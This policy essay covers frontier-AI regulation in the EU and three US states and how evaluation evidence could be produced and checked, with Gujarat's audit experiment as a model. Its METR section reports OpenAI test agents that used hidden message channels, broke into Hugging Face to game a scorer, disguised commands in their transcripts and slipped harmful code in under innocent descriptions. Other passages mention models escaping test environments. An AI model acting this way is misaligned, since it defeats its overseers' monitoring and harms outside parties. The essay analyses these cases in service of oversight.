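Article 53 of the AI Act applies to anyone who puts a general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, on the European market. The developer must keep technical documentation for the authorities, tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains that open-source developers can be exempt from some of the documentation requirements, but not from the copyright policy or the summary.

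Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses. It must also reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties require developers to create evidence, which the American chemicals law of 1976 did not. But the Act leaves most of the choice of tests to the developer, because it refers to standard protocols that don't yet exist for most dangers.

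A voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote in 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed it. Under its safety chapter, a company writes down how much risk it will accept and sends a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The company also promises to go ahead with a model only if the risk is acceptable, with a margin for uncertainty.

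On paper, inconclusive evidence counts against release under the Code, as it would under the affirmative safety proposal of Wasil and colleagues. They wanted a regulator to set the acceptable level of risk, but the Code leaves that to the company. If a signatory's own experts disagree about the results of its biology tests, it should hold the model back. If its managers decide the risk is acceptable, though, they can release the model and explain why in the report. The AI Office can object, but the company doesn't need its approval before release.

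### What the Commission can demand

The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began must comply by August 2027. Before enforcement started, officials depended on companies to cooperate voluntarily. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reports that OpenAI offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos had not led to access.

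The Commission can now go through these steps:

1. Under Article 91, it sends the developer a formal request for documents and information.
2. If the answers are not enough to judge whether the developer complies, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can also do this to investigate a systemic risk, and it can demand access through an interface or to the source code.
3. It can order the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
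4. Under Article 101, it can fine the developer for breaking the rules, for giving wrong, incomplete or misleading answers, and for refusing access to the model.

The Commission doesn't have to show that a model may be dangerous before it asks for evidence, so it avoids the position EPA was in. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), an executive at the software company Veeam expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system until a company proves that it complies could hurt more than a fine. Such an order would in effect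 put the burden of persuasion on the company, though only after the release.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set went to developers the Commission has not named and covered safety, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data, though some of these may sell only older models, which have more time to comply. The duty to publish is much easier to enforce than safety testing, because anyone can see that a summary is missing but nobody outside a company can see that it skipped a test. Requests like these come before any formal investigation, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

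The companies answered the safety questions, but their answers left gaps. On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about models that had escaped from their test environments. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told journalists in Lisbon that both companies had filed the incident reports the Act requires, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). But she did not know how many incidents there had been or which had happened in Europe, and the Commission had learned of some from the press. She thought this was partly because companies sometimes don't know what their own AI agents are doing. In such cases, a request for records won't help unless the company first searches its logs, as Anthropic did in July.

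Etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is also building secure test environments so that it can examine the most advanced models itself. The Commission would not say which models it might test or when.

### Plans that developers write for themselves

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes, which became law in March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes it as closer to California's law. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which its legislature passed by 110 votes to none in one chamber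 and 52 to 5 in the other, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

The main duties in all three laws apply to a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A company with an equally capable model but revenue of $400 million would have to report serious incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. Its report on a new model, however, would need only basic facts such as the release date, languages and intended uses.

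The laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps with a weapon, commits a serious crime unsupervised, or evades control. The laws don't cover a case in which a chatbot mistakes one man's heart attack for indigestion.

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025), requires the plan to describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous abilities, its use of outside testers, and the risks of models that only its staff use. The state does not set any thresholds or name any tests. When the developer releases a model, it must publish summaries of the assessments it made under its plan and of their results.

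The plan therefore determines how much evidence exists. A company that promises ten specific tests has to run all ten, while one that promises an "appropriate review" has to do much less. Breaking the plan is itself a violation, so a cautious company has a reason to promise little. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* makes vague promises slightly harder by requiring the company to describe "in detail" how it handles each subject.

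A company can also change its plan, but it must publish any material change and a justification within 30 days. It might therefore loosen a threshold, release a model that would have failed the old threshold, and publish the change a few weeks later. A court might not accept this, and the company would have to avoid misleading statements about its compliance in the meantime.

The laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. This exception protects honest mistakes, but it may also protect a developer that tested too little for a dangerous ability and reported no evidence of it.

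The penalties are small for companies of this size. California's limit is $1 million per violation, and the other two states allow up to $3 million for repeat violations. If each week of delay costs a developer $20 million, postponing a release by one day for an extra test costs more than California's maximum fine. A single fine is not the only deterrent, because fines for several violations could add up and a lawsuit by the state would damage a company's reputation. But only the attorney general can sue for these penalties and would ordinarily have to prove the violation, so a model stays on sale if the evidence about its safety is inconclusive.

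### Internal models and incidents

The three laws partly cover models that companies never release. A large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it proposes. The public can't see these summaries. An analysis for the California Legislature lists their confidentiality among several late changes to SB 53. Another of those changes cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

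California gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. OpenAI told the Australian government about the Medicare break-in 29 days after its security team recorded it. The state deadlines probably wouldn't have applied, though, because the laws cover only four kinds of incident. Three involve death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Establishing whether the Medicare model did that depends partly on the record of its reasoning, which OpenAI holds.

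*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed a much broader duty, under which developers would tell governments about cybersecurity incidents, "near misses" that caused no harm, current and planned training runs, and the results of all their safety evaluations. Such a rule would have covered the Medicare break-in. Several of the researchers worked at Google DeepMind, so the proposal did not come only from the industry's critics.

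### Audits in Illinois

Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires an outside audit. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls this a significant step beyond the other two laws, and Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes it as a move from transparency to verification. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the duties to publish a plan and hire an auditor begin in January 2028, a year after the rest of the law takes effect.

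Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire an auditor every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can see all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer published. The developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The developer then publishes a redacted version of the auditor's report and sends that version to the state, so the auditor sees evidence that officials have no clear right to see.

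The audit covers whether the company has complied with its duties, including the duty to follow its own plan. If the plan relies on a biology quiz that every recent model can pass, the auditor can confirm that the company gave the quiz and reported the score accurately. The law doesn't require the auditor to decide whether the model is safe, although it allows recommendations on how to improve compliance.

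### Voluntary promises to the American government

The federal government has no comparable law. In 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report the results of safety testing on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold the three states later used. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In June 2026 he signed an order creating a "voluntary framework" for giving officials early access to new models, with a central role for the National Security Agency, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed it, Fortune (2026) reported.

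On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). A company that hid a bad result would break its promise, but nobody could enforce the accord in court. The company could still be liable under a state or European law.

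Illinois would let a company follow a federal standard instead of the state's act, but only if the standard requires outside audits at least as strict as the act's. An unenforceable promise seems unlikely to qualify.

### The rules compared

| Instrument | Must the developer create evidence? | What must it hand over or publish? | Can the authority inspect the model? | Who loses if the evidence on safety is inconclusive? | Penalty for a false or missing statement |
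|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, for models with systemic risk | Documents on request, incident reports, a public summary of training data | Yes | Usually the Commission | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes | A safety plan and a report on each model, to the AI Office | Only through the Act | The developer, by its own judgement | None of its own, but the Act's fines apply |
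| California SB 53 | Only what its own plan requires | Its plan, summaries of tests, incident reports | No power in the act | The state | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Only what its own plan requires | The same, plus a statement of ownership and contacts | No power in the act | The state | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 (in stages from 2027) | Its own plan, plus a yearly audit | The same as New York, plus a redacted audit report | No, but an auditor can see the company's materials | The state | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
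| White House accord | By promise only | Nothing enforceable | No legal power | No one, as it sets up no decision on release | None |

### Where a developer has to persuade someone

These laws mostly impose a burden of production, and the American ones let developers decide much of what they must produce. A few provisions go further.

The clearest requirement protects employees. SB 53 forbids a developer to punish staff responsible for managing serious safety risks if they report a substantial danger or a breach of the law. Suppose a biologist who runs a company's virus tests tells the attorney general that managers hid a result, and the company dismisses her. She must first show that her report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for a legitimate reason. If the judge is only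 60 per cent sure that it would have, she wins. The company has the personnel files and knows why its managers acted, which supports placing this burden on it. But the judge is deciding why she lost her job, and that decision need not settle whether the model was safe.

In the EU, a developer whose model was trained with more than 10^25 operations can argue that the model poses no systemic risk. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the model stays classified as posing systemic risk. The developer therefore has the burden of persuasion, but if it fails, it only has to meet additional duties and can still sell the model. A developer that doesn't follow the Code must similarly show the Commission that it complies in another adequate way.

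Under the AI Act's separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, the maker must show that a system meets the legal requirements before selling it. The maker often assesses this itself, but many medical devices need approval from an outside body. The heart attack chatbot might need it too, depending on what its maker claims it can do. The EU has postponed these rules until December 2027, and until August 2028 for systems that are part of regulated products.

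New York and Illinois forbid large developers to operate a frontier model until they file a disclosure statement. The requirement resembles Europe's "no data, no market" rule for chemicals, but the statement contains only names, addresses, owners and contact details. A company that doesn't file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. New York's regulator can add reporting requirements, so it could later ask for evidence about safety.

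### Whether the burden should be heavier

Supporters of affirmative safety object that these laws let developers judge their own safety evidence. A company chooses the threshold, runs the tests, interprets the results and decides whether to release, and in the American states no official can block a release because the evidence is too weak. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, complained that AI companies "grade their own homework", according to AnIntent, which took the quote from another website.

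Legislators have considered stricter rules. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties and let the attorney general seek damages. An earlier version of SB 53 required annual audits starting in 2030. An analysis for the California Assembly justified the delay by citing the "nascent industry" of AI auditors. The final law dropped the audits. Audits were also contentious in Illinois, where some industry groups opposed them, according to the law firm Freeman Mathis & Gary.

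The main argument against a heavier burden is still that nobody knows how to meet it, as a commenter told Wasil in 2023. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that experts still disagree about which properties make a model dangerous and how to measure them. They think regulation should, at least for now, mainly help the public and policymakers understand the risks. Brookings similarly describes SB 53 as a way to build the evidence for later rules without halting AI development.

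Ball and Ramakrishnan also doubt that the number of training operations is a good way to decide which models need scrutiny. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in 2024, beat many larger models at coding but almost certainly fell below the 10^26 threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead select companies by their spending on research or computing and regulate everything those companies do. The three states' revenue test moves toward this approach, but it applies only to companies that have trained a model above the threshold.

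The immaturity of the tests is a good reason not to make release depend on passing one particular test, but a much weaker reason to accept only summaries. A regulator can learn from full transcripts, test logs and a copy of the model even before anyone agrees on test protocols, and the Commission can demand most of this material. SB 53 gives California no comparable power, although the legislature's stated reasons for the law included building a "robust and transparent evidence environment."

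## Dividing the work among developers, outside evaluators and governments

A regulator that can demand transcripts, test logs and a copy of a model still needs people who know how to use them. Most of those people work for developers, and a few work for nonprofits or government institutes. The type of evidence determines which of these organizations can produce it most cheaply.

### The cheapest producer of each kind of evidence

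Developers have a clear advantage in testing unreleased models. Their staff can run another test on machines where the model already runs, while an outside group needs a contract, secure equipment and someone to explain how everything works. Testing also has to start early. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the trouble arose much earlier in development.

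The advantage is even larger with training records, which the developer can look up and an outsider has to infer from the model's behaviour.

Governments know more than developers about threats described in classified files. A company could match their knowledge of nerve agents, for example, only by repeating secret research that it has no right to do.

A single developer cannot detect some kinds of misuse. A criminal could ask one chatbot how to obtain a chemical, another how to purify it and a third how to store it, and none of the three companies would see much to worry about. Each company can search its own logs more easily than anyone else, but another body has to combine the results.

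Replication, or running a test again to check the result, is less straightforward. The developer can repeat its own test most cheaply, but a repeat is worth less when the same people do it. If 20 of 100 models are dangerous, and 6 of these pass the developer's test along with all 80 safe models, about 7 per cent of the models that passed are dangerous. Most of the 6 will pass again if the developer repeats the test, because it still has whatever fault let them through. If 5 do, the share falls only to about 6 per cent. An outside team that designs its own test might let just 2 of the 6 through, which would reduce the share to about 2 per cent. The outside test would then catch 4 of the remaining dangerous models instead of 1, so it could cost four times as much and be equally good value.

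Outsiders can repeat a test only if the developer has described it properly. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what reports should disclose, including the system tested, the tools it could use, how testers brought out its abilities and how they checked the results.

### Producing, paying, checking and judging

The cost argument is only about who should produce the evidence. Somebody also has to pay for it, check it and decide whether it is good enough, and the party that can produce it most cheaply may be the wrong choice for all three tasks.

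If a developer can run a virus test for $2 million and a government laboratory would need $20 million, the developer should probably run it. But a developer that checks its own scoring will tend to miss mistakes in its own favor. It is also a poor judge of whether the results justify a release from which it expects to earn $100 million. A developer could pay for tests in a government laboratory without choosing the testers, just as American drug companies help pay for the FDA's reviews without choosing the reviewers.

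Most proposals for dividing evaluation work leave developers to produce the evidence and ask outsiders to check it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to confirm safety claims or add evidence for them, and to guard against blind spots. To check a pilot risk report that Anthropic produced in 2025, METR used unredacted internal documents, written answers and interviews with key staff.

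Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a more formal version, in which the developer states specific safety claims and evaluators working inside the company try to verify or falsify them. For example, a developer might claim that nothing in training rewarded a model for undermining the company's controls, and the evaluators could search the training records for rewards that did. But a developer can leave a danger out of its claims. If it says nothing about biological weapons, the evaluators have no claim to test on that subject, so someone other than the developer needs the power to add claims.

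### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Evidence from Indian factories suggests that who chooses and pays the auditor matters a great deal. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly audit, for which a private firm visits in three seasons and measures pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases. The plants chose and paid these firms. Safeguards included a limit of three years in a row with the same firm, and the regulator could strike off firms that filed false reports. Even so, plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that would have cost about 40,000 to do properly at a typical textile plant, and some firms were probably making up their readings.

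Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative with the state regulator. They took all 473 plants subject to these private audits around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, and placed a randomly chosen half under new rules for two years:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
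3. Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also took readings at ordinary plants, whose auditors did not know anyone would check their work. The results for airborne particles show what the old system had hidden.

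| Particle readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit | Ordinary plants | Plants under the new rules |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 73% | 39% |
| According to the colleges | 19% | 14% |

Auditors at ordinary plants reported 93 per cent of particle readings as within the limit, while the colleges found that 59 per cent exceeded it. Across all pollutants, ordinary auditors falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut such false reports by about 80 per cent. The improvement did not come from hiring better firms, because firms that worked under both systems at once also reported higher pollution at the plants under the new rules. Average pollution at those plants fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest ones.

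Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show which ones worked. They have weaker evidence that the bonus for accuracy helped on its own. They also argue that the parts depend on one another, because without the colleges' visits a plant could still pay an assigned auditor on the side, and without a proper fee an honest auditor could not afford to take the samples. The regulator's reputation probably mattered as well. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about one in ten of the plants, so they had reason to fear an accurate report.

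The experiment is good evidence that the structure of a market can corrupt its auditors even when the written rules are strict, but it would be hard to copy for AI for two reasons. In Gujarat, a college could show that an auditor was wrong because both used the same instruments and the law set a limit, whereas two competent AI evaluators can disagree about whether a model would help a beginner grow a virus. Gujarat also had 42 audit firms in the first year, which made random assignment possible, and far fewer groups can examine a leading AI model.

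### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in

As under Gujarat's old system, the company being examined chooses its outside AI evaluators and controls what they see. The fullest example is METR's investigation of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must break into a program through a particular flaw and retrieve a piece of data as proof.

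OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research to its offices for two days, then asked them back twice, for six days in all. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a store of software packages. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs are impossible to break into through the intended flaw, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Some also learned to disguise commands in their own transcripts, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained a disguised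 command.

Only OpenAI had these transcripts, so outsiders could not have produced the findings without its help. But the evidence improved because outsiders kept asking for more. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they reported that the collection was incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196, including some from the first set, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The agents in the final collection had written well over 95 per cent of the relevant messages, and the investigators revised their report substantially.

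There was still a good deal that they could not check:

- They could not question the main model involved, an internal research model. OpenAI said it had locked the model away after the incident, even from its own researchers.
- They could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.
- They worked on seven agreed questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The questions left out how training had produced the behaviour, whether OpenAI's repairs would work, and whether the break-in belonged to a wider pattern.
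- OpenAI set the dates, 26 June to 13 July. Its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and they went on breaking into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed thirty direct quotations from the agents' private reasoning, where the confidential version had over a hundred.

Wijk and colleagues wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from what the report points out. The limits on scope were probably more serious. California has since sued OpenAI, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general as saying that the break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". If he is right, the question the investigators could not ask mattered more than several they could. They knew of similar message boards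 in incidents at other companies, but only a body that received reports from every developer could easily have followed that up.

The amount of material was also a problem. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had to rely on AI agents to read most of them. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. When one agent tried to slip a harmful change into Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, the model's summary did not make clear that the agent was being deceptive. The investigators did not notice the model lying, but they could not rule out that it had misled them.

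As usual, METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 over the six days. OpenAI produced the raw evidence and paid for the computing, METR and Redwood checked the evidence, and nobody outside OpenAI was responsible for deciding what to do next. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation, including of the causes in training, could take weeks or months.

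### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company and publish their key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman promised that evaluators at OpenAI would have "employee-like access". Both promises go well beyond a few weeks of testing before a release. The negotiations that followed were mostly about who would control the results.

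Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites unnamed people familiar with the talks, who said that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, desks and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic can insist on narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without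 revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators' arrangements are more limited. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that the company wants to close the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what it understands itself.

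OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations a month later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the main terms:

- METR will study the largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) that OpenAI has carried out, and will set its own priorities within that run.
- Apollo Research will test four claims about whether models undermine their developers' controls. A team of six will work at OpenAI for four months.
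- Transluce, a nonprofit research group, will examine OpenAI's own tests of how its models behave. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* puts the length of this work at six weeks.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers to find and fix faults, which makes it more of a contractor than a checker.

Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports complaints that this falls well short of employee-like access. None of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo can talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved in advance, though it can ask for others. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual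 property or technical difficulty. OpenAI replies that no standards for this kind of work exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

Apollo cannot publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, which greatly affects what the public will learn. Suppose an engineer mentions that the team switched off a monitoring tool for a month because it slowed training. If the records don't show this and OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and how the refusal limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such reporting rights "meta-transparency" and treats them as an essential part of the agreement, because they let readers see roughly where the gaps are.

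Employees also have to feel safe enough to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, saying they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), and one said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Outsiders can't tell which account is right, but either could make the remaining staff more cautious.

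These arrangements fix only part of the conflict of interest that corrupted the Gujarat audits. METR and other nonprofits use their own money, so they don't depend on a company's fee. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will directly pay Accenture, the consulting firm that became its first embedded evaluator, and that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. In every case the company still picks the evaluator, and nobody repeats a sample of the work.

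### Testing by governments before release

Government institutes have the advantages of classified knowledge and not needing to win the next contract. OpenAI says its systems improved in concrete ways because of work on capabilities and on safeguards against biological misuse by the UK's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A developer has reason to speak well of the agencies that test it, but an admission that they found things to improve is more credible than a claim that they found nothing.

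Neither institute can require a company to show it a model, as AISI found with Mythos 5.1. The American scheme has depended on the president's changing views as well as the companies' consent. CIO Dive reports that in May 2026 Donald Trump dropped an order on voluntary pre-release reviews on the day he was due to sign it, saying he didn't want to get in the way of the country's lead over China. A month later he signed the order on voluntary early access.

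### Security, goodwill, staff and money

Developers object that giving outsiders access creates more ways for secrets to leak. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key to publicly available models and later probed METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but a group that stored unreleased models or records of successful attacks would be a more attractive target. Companies also worry that an evaluator will carry ideas to a rival, and they have discussed having staff watch evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

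Having evaluators work on site answers much of this objection. The danger also looks smaller when compared with the risks inside a company, because in July OpenAI's own test agents gained administrator rights on part of its infrastructure. But the remedies have drawbacks. An employee may say less to an evaluator when a colleague is watching, and a ban on working at two companies would spread a small number of experts even more thinly.

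Evaluators' dependence on developers' goodwill is harder to fix. Wijk and colleagues were unusually open about it. They wrote that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had affected their judgement in drafting, editing and agreeing redactions, though they stood by their findings. Rumman Chowdhury, a former American science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". The Gujarat auditors faced the same pressure, although they were protecting a fee and METR is protecting access. A legal right to enter the company would remove most of this pressure, because an evaluator that published an unwelcome finding could still come back.

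Governments may lack the staff to run such a system. They would need fewer people if they left most of the testing to others and only assigned evaluators, repeated a sample of their work and made decisions. Gujarat's regulator, which was responsible for about 20,000 plants, relied on private firms for the audits and on colleges for the repeat visits. But a team of economists designed the experiment, raised the money and assigned the auditors, so it doesn't show that an ordinary agency could manage this alone. The evaluators are short of people too. A security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* welcomed METR's access but argued that six people cannot audit a leading AI company, and compared them with the large teams of examiners who work permanently inside big banks.

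Checking, like testing, would burden small developers most. A start-up could not easily pay for the computing that METR used in its six days at OpenAI. A central fund could cover the cost of checks and charge each developer a share of its revenue. At 0.1 per cent, a developer with revenue of $20 billion would contribute $20 million a year, and one with $5 million would contribute $5,000. Donations could also help, and METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But donors can stop giving, and they may not want to pay for the repetitive checking that produced the improvement in Gujarat.

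### One possible division of tasks

The following arrangement would give each task to a party with the means and a reason to do it well. It would apply only to models above some threshold of scale, so it would not apply to a start-up that adapts an existing model for dentists.

| Evidence | Who produces it | Who pays | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of unreleased models | Developer | Developer | An assigned evaluator, on site |
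| Training-data records | Developer | Developer | The same evaluator, by sampling |
| Danger of advice about weapons | Government staff with clearance, using the developer's model | Government | A second cleared team |
| Misuse and incidents across companies | Each developer reports, and a public body combines the reports | Developers for their own logs, government for the rest | Evaluators, by sampling the logs |
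| Replication | The assigned evaluator, with tests of its own design | Central fund | Another evaluator or a government laboratory, for one assessment in five |

In every row, the regulator decides whether the evidence is good enough. For the virus test, the developer would first write down what it intends to claim, and the regulator could add to the list. The regulator would then draw an evaluator at random from an approved group. The developer would run its tests and log every run. Meanwhile, the evaluator would read a sample of transcripts, speak to staff in private and design at least one test that the developer hadn't seen. The evaluator would publish its conclusions and what it could not check, and the regulator could hear the confidential details.

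This arrangement depends on having enough evaluators to choose from. With only three or four capable groups, a random draw would change little, and developers would soon know all of them well. The central fund would have to pay for training new evaluators, perhaps for several years, before random assignment made much difference. Until then, the regulator could choose the evaluator itself, which would at least take the choice away from the developer.

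It also assumes that the repeat checks can show when an evaluator has done bad work. They can catch invented scores or unread transcripts, but not yet a reasonable judgement that later proves wrong. An accuracy bonus like Gujarat's would therefore be premature, because it might reward evaluators only for agreeing with whoever checked them. Flat fees are safer until most specialists agree on test protocols.

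The law would have to give the assigned evaluator a right of access, since a developer could otherwise turn away anyone it hadn't chosen. Several countries would need to accept the same evaluator's work, or a developer might have to host a separate team for each one.

The regulator must also be willing to act on bad news. The Gujarat plants cut their pollution after watching their neighbours lose electricity, and an AI developer that expected no consequences would have less reason to respond to an honest report. A government that wants its own companies to beat another country's also has a conflict of interest. Publishing the evaluators' conclusions would make them harder for the regulator to ignore, though the public could still not judge what stayed secret.
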